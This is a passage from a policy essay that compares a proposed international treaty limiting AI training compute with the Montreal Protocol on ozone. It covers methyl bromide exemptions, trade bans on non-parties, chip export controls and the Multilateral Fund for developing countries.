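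No government has a comparable estimate for AI, and any estimate would depend on what the government believed about the danger. Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, discussed the ozone precedent in his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that accepts this gains nothing by racing, and its position is closer to that of the United States on ozone. If a government instead thinks its engineers could control such a system, it sees an enormous prize for whoever builds it first, and its best choice may be to race even if every rival stops.

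### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a test of how much of the treaty's success came from its rules and how much from the availability of substitutes. It was subject to the same adjustment procedure and the same panels as CFCs, but its users had much weaker alternatives.

Farmers injected methyl bromide into soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. It killed weeds, fungi and worms in one treatment. Other fumigants, such as chloropicrin, usually controlled only some of these, and several were toxic enough to face limits of their own. The maker of iodomethane, a promising replacement, withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after fierce opposition over its safety.

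The parties required industrial countries to cut methyl bromide from its 1991 level by 25 percent in 1999, 50 percent in 2001 and 70 percent in 2003, and to end its use in 2005. They also let governments apply for "critical use" exemptions if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no feasible alternative.

In 2005, when methyl bromide was supposed to be phased out, the United States received exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, to be met partly from stockpiles. The previous year's limit had been lower, at 30 percent. The exemptions shrank each year after that, and the last one for American growers, for 2016, was about 1 percent of the 1991 amount. The limits never covered fumigation of traded goods against pests, which still uses thousands of tonnes a year.

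The interests around methyl bromide were different too. Strawberry growers in California and tomato growers in Florida bore the cost directly, and they competed with Mexican farms that had until 2015 to stop using the chemical. Its producers had no obvious successor to sell the growers at several times the price. This was much closer to Oye and Maxwell's Olsonian situation.

The treaty still worked for methyl bromide, but more slowly. The schedule held, exemptions needed approval every year, and growers changed their methods. If the substitutes available under compute limits were as poor as those for methyl bromide, a firm end date with shrinking exemptions might still be enough. But an eleven-year delay would matter far more for AI, and exemptions would be harder to limit. Companies and governments would claim them for the uses where smaller models do worst, which are also the uses that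 need the largest training runs.

### What could replace a frontier model

AI companies sell the same capability that worries people who want a limit. If a customer wants a model that can run a research project for a week without help, no obviously safer product does the same job.

Each new CFC substitute made the ozone limits easier to tighten, but a compute cap would encourage researchers to develop more efficient methods, which would weaken the cap. The American chip export rules may already have had a similar effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with the rules at the time. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to get around the slow connections.

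In his talk, Scher called the idea of banning AI research "only a little crazy" because governments already forbid some kinds of research. But he conceded that checking compliance across borders looks hard and is one of the plan's weak points.

Others think the useful part of AI can be separated from the dangerous part. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would have companies build "Tool AI" instead, which may be very good at one job, or general but under close human control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a related system, "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate how likely its answers are to be right, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

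AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of a narrow substitute. It changed a field of biology, and its main developers won a Nobel Prize. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, each capable of about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the run used at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring only at 10²² FLOP, so a company could build something similar without asking permission.

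The ozone experience suggests looking at one use at a time, as the EPA's engineers did for foams, solvents and air conditioners. Protein prediction, translation, transcription and weather forecasting may never need a frontier model. Software development is a harder case because customers pay for models that can do longer tasks with less supervision, and because it is central to the companies' plans for automating their own research. Coding might end up with exemptions from a compute treaty, as strawberry growing did from the phaseout of methyl bromide.

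Nobody has shown that Scientist AI could be trained with little compute. If a trustworthy system without goals needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a cap at 10²⁴ would ban it along with dangerous systems. A treaty could exempt it, but inspectors would then have to judge what kind of system a training run was producing, which a compute limit is supposed to make unnecessary.

### The AI companies in 2026

The ozone precedent also depended on producers who could make money from the change. The comparison with AI companies is discouraging.

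| | CFCs in the late 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $2.7 billion worldwide | About $65 billion at Anthropic alone |
| Share of the leading producers' business | About 2 percent at DuPont | Nearly all at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Trend in profits | Flat prices and spare capacity | Rapid growth in sales, heavy investment |
| Price of the likely substitute | 5 to 10 times higher | Often lower |

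The CFC figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The Anthropic figure is for the end of July, projects recent sales over a full year, and comes from a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Scher makes the same point by comparing a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, though the first is yearly sales and the second is the price of a whole company. Investment in AI is also much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

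The last row of the table may matter most. DuPont could expect to sell less of its CFC substitutes than it had sold of CFCs, but at a higher price. A narrow model is usually cheaper to run than a frontier model, and a small company may be able to make one. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have little reason to want their customers to switch to narrow models.

Some AI companies could still profit from a cap. If a treaty let people keep using existing models, as MIRI's draft does, the companies with the best models would be protected from new competitors, much like CFC producers with quotas. Companies trying to catch up would lose the most, and Nvidia would lose sales. These different interests could divide the industry and create the kind of coalition that Maxwell and Briscoe recommend, but the protection would also give critics good reason to call the treaty a cartel.

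The companies' statements fit this pattern only loosely. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which OpenAI promised to match. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg was cooler about the idea and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that is behind.

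Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it rewrote its safety policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The change is understandable, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and DuPont made a similar argument about European producers in 1986. But DuPont never withdrew its 1975 pledge, and senators quoted it in a letter to the company 13 years later. DuPont denied that the letter had affected its decision. However, when its officials visited Senate offices to explain the new policy, they skipped that of Robert Stafford, the senator behind the letter.

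Amodei's essay resembles DuPont's 1986 statement much more than its 1988 one. In both the essay and the 1986 statement, a leading producer accepts that growth can't continue unchecked, offers a modest step, and makes anything costly depend on what its competitors do. The AI executives are much more worried than DuPont, which still saw no immediate hazard, and they have much more to lose. OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in September, but the decision concerns one model and OpenAI could reverse it next month.

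The AI equivalent of DuPont's 1988 announcement would be a leading company saying that it intends to stop training models above some size, whatever its rivals do, and pressing governments to require the same of everyone. No company has done so. DuPont made its announcement after two years of expecting limits and preparing substitutes to sell. AI companies do not yet expect limits that would make them prepare, and it isn't clear what they would sell instead.

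## Trade bans against states outside the treaty

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because it expected them to bind its foreign competitors too. But the Montreal Protocol bound only the states that joined it. A country that stayed out could have kept making cheap CFCs and sold them, or refrigerators containing them, to everyone else. Factories might also have moved there as the limits tightened elsewhere. Economists call this leakage. The negotiators dealt with it in Article 4, which restricted trade with outsiders and so gave them a reason to join.

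### What Article 4 banned

The table summarises the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*. The listed chemicals were CFCs and halons, and the treaty entered into force in January 1989.

| Trade with non-parties | What parties had to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of listed chemicals | Ban them | Within one year |
| Exports of listed chemicals | Developing-country parties ban them | From January 1993 |
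| Imports of products containing the chemicals | Agree a list of products, then ban them | List within three years, ban a year after it takes effect |
| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decide whether a ban is feasible | Within five years |
| Technology for making or using the chemicals | Discourage its export | From the start |
| Subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees and insurance for exports that would help an outsider make the chemicals | Offer no new ones | From the start |

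The first ban, on the chemicals themselves, was the easiest to enforce because customs officers can test what is in a drum. The ban on products stopped countries outside the treaty from evading the first ban by exporting their CFCs inside refrigerators. The parties' 1991 list of banned products covered car air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and the ingredients of some foams.

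Products made with CFCs but not containing them were much harder to ban. Customs officers could not tell circuit boards washed in CFC-113 from boards washed in water, because both were clean when shipped. In November 1993, the parties decided in Decision V/17 that a ban was not feasible (UNEP, *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*). Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that experts had judged a ban impracticable, and that the parties never adopted one and turned out not to need it.

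The rules on technology and finance were meant to stop states outside the treaty from building new CFC plants. They did not apply to equipment for containing, recycling or destroying the chemicals, or to technology for replacing them. A government could therefore insure the sale of a recycling machine to one of these states, but not the sale of a CFC factory.

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 let a meeting of the parties exempt a non-party from the import bans if it fully complied with the limits and with Article 4 itself, and had submitted data to prove it. An exempt state would have had to cut off its own trade with other non-parties, so it could not have passed their goods on to the parties. The exemption also meant that the bans punished a country for making too many CFCs and not merely for failing to sign.

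### Rules that supported the bans

The treaty could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. Most of the market was therefore already inside the treaty when the trade bans began. If a few small countries had been able to start the treaty alone, the bans would have cut off their own trade in these substances with the rest of the world.

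Another rule dealt with exports from industrial countries to non-parties, which the 1987 version of Article 4 did not ban. From January 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would be counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 80, so the exports used up part of the allowance for its own users. The London Amendment banned these exports altogether from the same date.

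The amended version of UNEP's *Article 4* also defines a non-party separately for each substance, as a state that has not agreed to the limits on that substance. A country that accepted the limits on CFCs but rejected those on HCFCs could still trade CFCs with the other parties, but it would eventually lose its trade with them in HCFCs. This gave states a reason to ratify amendments, though the pressure could be slow to arrive. The parties listed HCFCs in 1992, but the trade bans on them began only in 2004.

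### The point at which joining pays

Without trade bans, a country that stayed outside the ozone treaty could have benefited from other countries' cuts without making any itself, and might have gained some of their industry. Barrett argues that the bans made staying out a disadvantage once enough countries had joined. An outsider loses far more when a hundred countries refuse to trade with it than when only five do.

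A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that joining costs a country 4 units, after counting whatever it gains from its own cuts, and that its trade with each party is worth 0.1. If it stays out, it loses that trade:

gain from joining = (0.1 × number of parties) − 4

The gain is zero at 40 parties, so joining pays once there are more than 40. But a country that joins also has to stop trading with the outsiders that remain. Ruhr University Bochum (2021), in lecture slides on a later version of Barrett's model, counts that loss as well:

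gain from joining = (0.1 × number of parties) − (0.1 × remaining outsiders) − 4

The table assumes a world of 100 equal countries.

| Countries already in | Gain, simple version | Gain, counting trade lost with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.0 | −9.9 |
| 40 | 0 | −5.9 |
| 60 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| 70 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 99 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The extra loss moves the tipping point from 40 countries to about 70. Both versions have two stable outcomes. Either no country joins because none wants to be first, or nearly all join because none wants to be left out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a problem like climate change is at best a coordination game, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the others to do. A trade ban therefore can't get a treaty started, but it can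 bring in the remaining countries once enough have joined.

This is why the two-thirds rule mattered. In the example, a country's trade with all 99 others is worth 9.9. If members have two-thirds of that trade, a joiner keeps 6.6 and gives up 3.3, for a net gain of 3.3. Any country whose costs are below 3.3 would join at once, and each of them would make joining more attractive to the next. Countries with costs of 4 would follow when members had about 70 percent of the trade. (CFC consumption is only a rough guide to trade, so the real tipping point could have been higher or lower.)

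The threat also has to be credible. Barrett points out that harsh punishments tend to be less credible, since they often hurt the punisher too. The CFC bans were credible because they kept business from moving to countries outside the treaty, which gave the parties their own reasons to enforce them. He contrasts them with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Under its penalty rule, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to approve its own limit for that period, so it could ask for one generous enough to absorb the penalty.

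### Whether the bans made countries join

Barrett calls the trade restriction the main incentive for countries to join and comply, and says the parties never had to impose it because the threat was enough. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* similarly reports that the market open to outsiders shrank as membership grew, until they had almost no choice but to join.

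It is difficult to test whether the threat of trade bans brought countries into the Montreal Protocol, because a threat that works perfectly leaves almost no record. High membership isn't enough to prove that it did. Nearly every country also joined the 1992 UN climate convention, which had no trade bans, though Barrett notes that the convention required nobody to cut emissions. The Montreal Protocol did require cuts, which makes its membership more impressive. But substitutes for the restricted chemicals, a fund for developing countries and a great deal of publicity arrived in the same few years, and any of these could have brought countries in.

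The trade bans had a mixed early record. DeSombre reports that by the time of the London negotiations, the only major CFC-using developing countries in the treaty were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela, although the bans had been in the text since 1987. She thinks the trade rules gave a clear incentive to countries that wanted CFCs but did not make them, since joining guaranteed their supply, but a much weaker one to producers. Mexico was the only developing-country producer to sign at first, and China and India could have supplied themselves and each other. If enough countries had bought from them, a second trading bloc might have formed outside the treaty.

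Forecasters expected China and India to use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008, so the treaty could not succeed without them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the industrial countries had agreed to pay for their transition away from CFCs. DeSombre credits the payments for their joining. The order of events supports her, at least for countries that produced CFCs.

South Korea is better evidence that the bans worked. It was a big exporter of cars, refrigerators and electronics, and it joined in February 1992, eight months after the parties had agreed which products to ban. The threat of bans still has some effect. The Kigali Amendment bans trade in HFCs with countries outside it from 2033, and American manufacturers raised the risk of losing export markets when they urged the Senate to ratify it. The bans probably mattered most to countries like these, which earned a lot from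 selling to members.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. The difference could be partly because governments attach trade penalties to the agreements they care about most.

### Whether trade law allows such bans

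The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids its members to ban imports or to treat one member's products worse than another's. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required its parties to do both. The GATT makes exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

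No government has challenged the ozone bans under the GATT or at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over enforcing the GATT in 1995. Almost every country soon joined the treaty, so few were left outside it to complain. Paragraph 8 would also have helped the parties defend themselves, because a country that cut its CFCs could escape the import bans without joining.

Trager and colleagues think similar restrictions on AI would probably be legal. Besides the health exception, they point to one for essential security interests, which governments can invoke largely on their own judgement. A WTO panel might still apply a "necessity test" that weighs:

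- how important the goal is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how severely it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

They have no serious doubt that the goal is important. How much a ban would contribute to it, and what the alternatives are, would depend on the ban's design, so a ban would be easier to defend if it followed an agreed international standard and could be shown to work.

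Law may matter less than power when countries impose such bans. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. Barrett worries that a blunt ban enforcing a treaty other countries see as unfair may only lead to a trade war. In October 2025, after the United States had widened its restrictions on Chinese companies, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended their new rules within weeks.

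### Where the chip supply chain is narrow

The AI counterpart to an embargo on CFCs would be an embargo on AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacture and ASML in lithography are three of the four bottlenecks in the supply chain. According to If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Those plants need ASML's machines to print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The fourth bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Two or three companies dominate that market.

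A government that controls any one of these stages can badly damage an outsider's AI industry. CFC production had no such stage. DeSombre describes CFCs as cheap, safe and easy to produce, and China and India already had their own factories. AI chips are also fairly easy to recognise by their large memory and specialised parts for multiplying grids of numbers, so a ban on them need not stop trade in phone chips made on the same production lines.

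### American export controls

The United States has used these bottlenecks against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips and of chip-making equipment. The rules have since moved in both directions:

- In October 2023 the government extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had slowed down to stay within the first rules.
- In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory.
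- In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before it took effect.
- In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, a chip with about a seventh of the H100's computing speed.
- In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25 percent.
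- In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications for chips of about that level case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them.

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 2022 controls as the beginnings of an unofficial non-proliferation regime. It proposes formalizing this regime through a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had not passed an international agency's checks.

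Article 4 helped recruit members because a state could escape the trade bans by joining the treaty or by having a meeting of the parties exempt it. China can't get the present chip controls lifted by limiting its training runs, because there is no treaty for it to join and no meeting that could exempt it. These controls can slow a rival down, but they give it no reason to accept a compute limit. Washington could offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement, though each chip it sells to China beforehand leaves it with less to offer.

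The revenue deals also show the weak point of a chip embargo. Unlike the CFC bans, which protected the members' own producers, a chip embargo costs Nvidia, TSMC and ASML sales, so they will keep pressing their governments for exceptions. By Barrett's standard, a chip embargo is a less credible threat than the CFC bans were, unless governments fear the outsider's AI enough to accept the losses.

### Trade rules in the AI proposals

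Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to a superintelligence without supervision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion text to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the export rules. An international agency would have to authorise and track every sale of AI chips and the equipment to make them.

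| Goods | Sales between parties | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the agency weighs the risk of diversion or withdrawal | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | Unrestricted | Only with the agency's authorisation and tracking |

A presumption of denial means that the agency refuses unless there is a good reason not to. The last row covers far more than AI, because the draft counts any chip from a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. That includes the chips in most phones and many other electronic devices. A country that stayed outside might therefore need the agency's permission to import ordinary processors, which would put pressure even on states with no interest in AI.

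Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because, according to the notes on the website, AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. A country might join the treaty, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraw. This was less of a risk for the parties to the Montreal Protocol, because a CFC plant was not hard to build without their help.

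The draft leaves one large loophole, because a company in a non-party state could still rent chips in a member's data centre over the internet. According to the notes, this is acceptable because the agency would be monitoring those chips anyway, and the parties could ban remote access later.

Like the ozone treaty, an AI treaty would need some way to deal with Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a member of the UN and could not join the Montreal Protocol, although it has followed the protocol's limits voluntarily. If it could not join an AI treaty either, the draft's export rule might stop ASML from sending machines to the place where nearly all the most advanced chips are made. The chip rules include no exemption for outsiders that keep to the limits, so the parties would need something like paragraph 8 from the start.

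The draft also lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build a superintelligence. These include cyber operations to sabotage the work. Except in an emergency, the party should first try trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. States outside the treaty would have more to fear than lost trade, though the threat might be harder to believe for a state with nuclear weapons.

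Trager and colleagues also suggest restricting imports. A new International AI Organization would certify whole countries, not individual companies, as meeting minimum safety standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. If the American regulator finds that a country's safety oversight does not meet international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

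A ban on importing products made with uncertified models would run into the problem that defeated the Montreal Protocol parties in 1993. A car whose body was designed with an uncertified model looks the same as any other car, just as a circuit board washed in CFC-113 looked like one washed in water. Inspectors could tell them apart by tracing each product through its whole supply chain, as some certifiers do for sustainably harvested wood, but that would be a huge task if most companies used AI. A narrower ban on AI services, such as paid access to an uncertified model, looks much more practical because the model itself is being sold.

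Their plan is also designed to keep governments committed. A country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, so enforcement would be the default and anyone who wanted an exception would have to fight for it. Article 4 similarly made the bans an obligation of membership. But the paper concedes that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of exits. The tipping point also works in reverse, so if membership in the 100-country example fell from 75 to 65, every remaining member would be better off leaving.

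### Countries that can supply themselves

The threat of losing trade is only as strong as the outsider's need for it. In the simple version of the example, suppose that a country can replace part of the trade it would lose, either by making the goods itself or by buying them from other outsiders:

parties needed before joining pays = 40 ÷ (1 − share replaced)

| Share of lost trade the outsider can replace | Parties needed |
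|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 75% | 160 |
| 80% | 200 |

At 80 percent, it would take more countries than there are in the world. This calculation illustrates DeSombre's point about China and India. Applied to AI, it suggests that chip embargoes would work badly on China but well on countries such as the Gulf states, which are buying AI chips for large data centres but don't make them.

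China is trying to move down that table. Its leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness over a decade ago and have since put tens of billions of dollars into the industry, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. The results have been uneven, but Chinese companies have made progress at some of the bottlenecks. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor, which its Chinese manufacturer had made without extreme ultraviolet machines.

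China's chip programme began years before the American controls, so they can't have caused it, but they may well have sped it up. The controls brought Chinese chip designers customers who had preferred Nvidia, much as limits on CFCs guaranteed buyers for DuPont's substitutes. Beijing added to this effect in 2025, when its regulators pressed companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 even though Washington had agreed to allow its sale.

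Controls on chipmaking equipment, by contrast, hinder domestic production by making each chip slower and more expensive to produce. A government that wanted to keep China dependent might do best to sell it chips but refuse it the machines to make them. Those sales, however, would also supply the computing power for the large training runs that a compute treaty is supposed to prevent. Nobody knows how far China's industry would have got by now without any controls, so claims that they have clearly backfired or succeeded deserve caution.

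Even partial self-sufficiency in chips may be enough to defeat a strict limit. With chips as fast as those in the earlier example of a training run, a country would need only about 290 of them, running for 100 days, to reach the drafts' ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If those chips were half as fast, together they could do a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly 350 times the ban threshold. An embargo could keep China from matching the largest American data centres, but it could not hold China below that threshold, so China would need some other reason to agree to the limit.

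## Extra time and money for developing countries

In 1987 China and India needed a reason beyond the trade bans to accept limits. Both could make their own CFCs, so the bans barely threatened them, and hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own a refrigerator. The treaty offered them extra time to comply, but that was not enough. In 1990 the parties added money, and both countries joined within two years.

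### The 1987 terms

The original Article 5, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's handbook, let a developing country delay each step of the schedule by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs" if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person. It had to stay under that limit throughout the delay. Its later cuts would be measured from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower.

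This was far more than poor countries used, but far less than the roughly one kilogram per person that rich countries had been using. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), one delegate at the London meeting complained that the rules held developing countries 70 percent below the level of developed ones. He said his own developing country had been turning investors away because of its CFC quota.

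The 1987 text also had the parties "facilitate" aid, credits and access to substitutes for developing countries, but it named no sum and created no body to pay it. A few Western companies owned most of the substitutes. A country that closed its own CFC plants might have to buy a patented replacement at several times the price, and India in particular worried about depending on foreign technology, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) explains. Fairness was also an issue, since industrial countries had released most of the CFCs already in the air.

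### The London bargain

At the London meeting, industrial countries committed to the phaseout by 2000 and agreed to pay the extra costs developing countries would face in following ten years later. The money would come from a new Multilateral Fund, with each donor's share based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own expenses. Some delegates had wanted to base shares on each country's CFC consumption in 1986, which would have been closer to making polluters pay.

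The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million. Donors promised another $40 million if China joined and $40 million more if India did. *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) gave the total as "as much as $240 million", a quarter of it from the United States. Margaret Thatcher similarly offered at least $9 million from Britain, and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

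The condition meant that donors did not pay for countries that stayed out, and that China and India knew the Fund would grow if they joined. Both delegations told the London meeting that they would recommend joining. China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991, and within a week the parties had raised the Fund to $200 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). India acceded on 19 June 1992.

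The Fund cost its donors little. On the EPA's figures, the United States stood to gain about $2.2 trillion more from the Montreal terms if other countries followed them than if it acted alone. That gain reflects cuts by every other country, not only developing ones, but it is still far larger than the US share of the Fund's first budget, which was about $60 million. Even so, one large prospective donor insisted that the arrangement should set no precedent for other negotiations, and UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which created the Fund, includes a sentence to that effect.

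### What the Fund pays for

A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the Fund, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. If the committee can't reach consensus, it votes by the London rule for adjustments, which requires a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects.

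The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the difference between converting and carrying on as before:

grant = cost of conversion + extra running costs for a limited period − savings

Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1.2 million of new equipment and $100,000 for patents and retraining. The new coolant costs an extra $150,000 a year, which the Fund covers for two years. After subtracting the $200,000 that the new production line saves in materials, the grant would be $1.4 million. Engineers could check each of these items, which kept most arguments about money fairly narrow.

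Disagreements over the cost of closing whole industries were larger. India asked for $250 million to end its CFC production, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. In 1999 the committee granted $82 million over ten years, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000).

Money also arrived late, and projects lagged. By June 1991 the Fund had received only $12.7 million, and France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were among the countries behind on their payments in 1992, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that the first $570 million of grants was supposed to eliminate about 84,000 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, but countries had phased out only 20,487 tonnes by the end of 1996.

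The Fund kept growing. Donors had contributed $5 billion by November 2023, and the Stimson Center puts the Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 at nearly $1 billion.

### Compliance that depends on payment

The London Amendment also tied the developing countries' obligations to the donors'. Paragraph 5 of UNEP's *Article 5* states that developing countries' capacity to meet the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial help and the transfer of technology. If the help falls short, a country can use the following procedure:

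1. It notifies the secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still can't comply because the help was inadequate.
2. The secretariat passes the notice to all parties, which consider it at their next meeting and decide what to do.
3. Until they decide, nobody can use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country.

The clause does not automatically release a country from the limit, but it gives donors a reason to pay, because they could lose the limit if funding falls short.

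Technology was harder to promise than money. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the London meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee technology transfer "because they do not own the technology" (Hansard, 1990). A delegate at the meeting had pointed out that the same governments were able to write laws to stop the export of CFC technology.

### What countries did with the ten years

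The extra time created a risk that exempt countries would increase their consumption while everyone else cut. They had an incentive to do so because higher consumption in their baseline years, which were still in the future, would raise their baselines. Industrial countries did not have this incentive because their baseline year, 1986, had ended before they signed.

The table compares China's and India's official baselines with what each country could have consumed in the mid-1990s at 0.3 kilograms per person. All figures are in weighted tonnes a year.

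| | Allowed at 0.3 kg per person | 1995–97 average |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 360,000 | about 58,000 |
| India | about 290,000 | about 6,700 |

Together the two allowances came to more than half of world consumption in 1986, but the countries used only a tenth of them. Chinese consumption grew in the early 1990s, but by then substitutes were on sale, the Fund was paying factories to convert, and exporters had customers who no longer wanted CFCs. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered.

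Developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in July 1999, and many were late, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. When the parties moved the industrial countries' phaseout deadline from 2000, the date agreed in London, to 1996, they kept the developing countries' deadline at 2010, ten years after the London date and 14 years after the new one. China closed its last CFC plants for ordinary uses in 2007, though illegal ones appeared later.

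The delay was affordable because the exempt countries started from so little.

### Who would need help under a compute limit

A compute treaty could not simply copy the 0.3-kilogram test. China has far less computing power per person than the United States, so a per-person test would class it as a developing country again, although its best companies train models close to the frontier. It would make more sense to base the test on whether a country has a developer able to train a model above the cap. Nearly all countries, including some rich ones, have no such developer.

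These countries would give up little by promising not to train frontier models, since they couldn't train one soon. Their promise would still be worth paying for, because a foreign company could build a data centre on their territory or buy chips through them. The drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that a few hundred chips would be enough to exceed. The treaty would need these governments to register clusters, admit inspectors and refuse to host prohibited runs.

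The Fund's formula works badly for AI. Invoices show what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but a country with no AI industry has nothing to convert. It would instead lose the chance to build an industry later, which nobody can price. Any compensation would therefore be a negotiated sum or a benefit in kind.

Access to existing models would be the cheapest benefit to provide, because serving one more country costs little. But anyone can already download good models from companies such as DeepSeek, so access is worth offering only if the restricted models are much better. The restricted models also belong to companies, so Patten's difficulty with technology applies here too.

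Governments have more control over chips, since they can license exports. But at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the Fund's entire first budget of $240 million would buy only 8,000, about a third of the number in the earlier example of a frontier training run. The chips could also be used to train a prohibited model, so a donor would probably want them kept in a monitored building.

### Proposals for sharing the benefits

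*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on yearly profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

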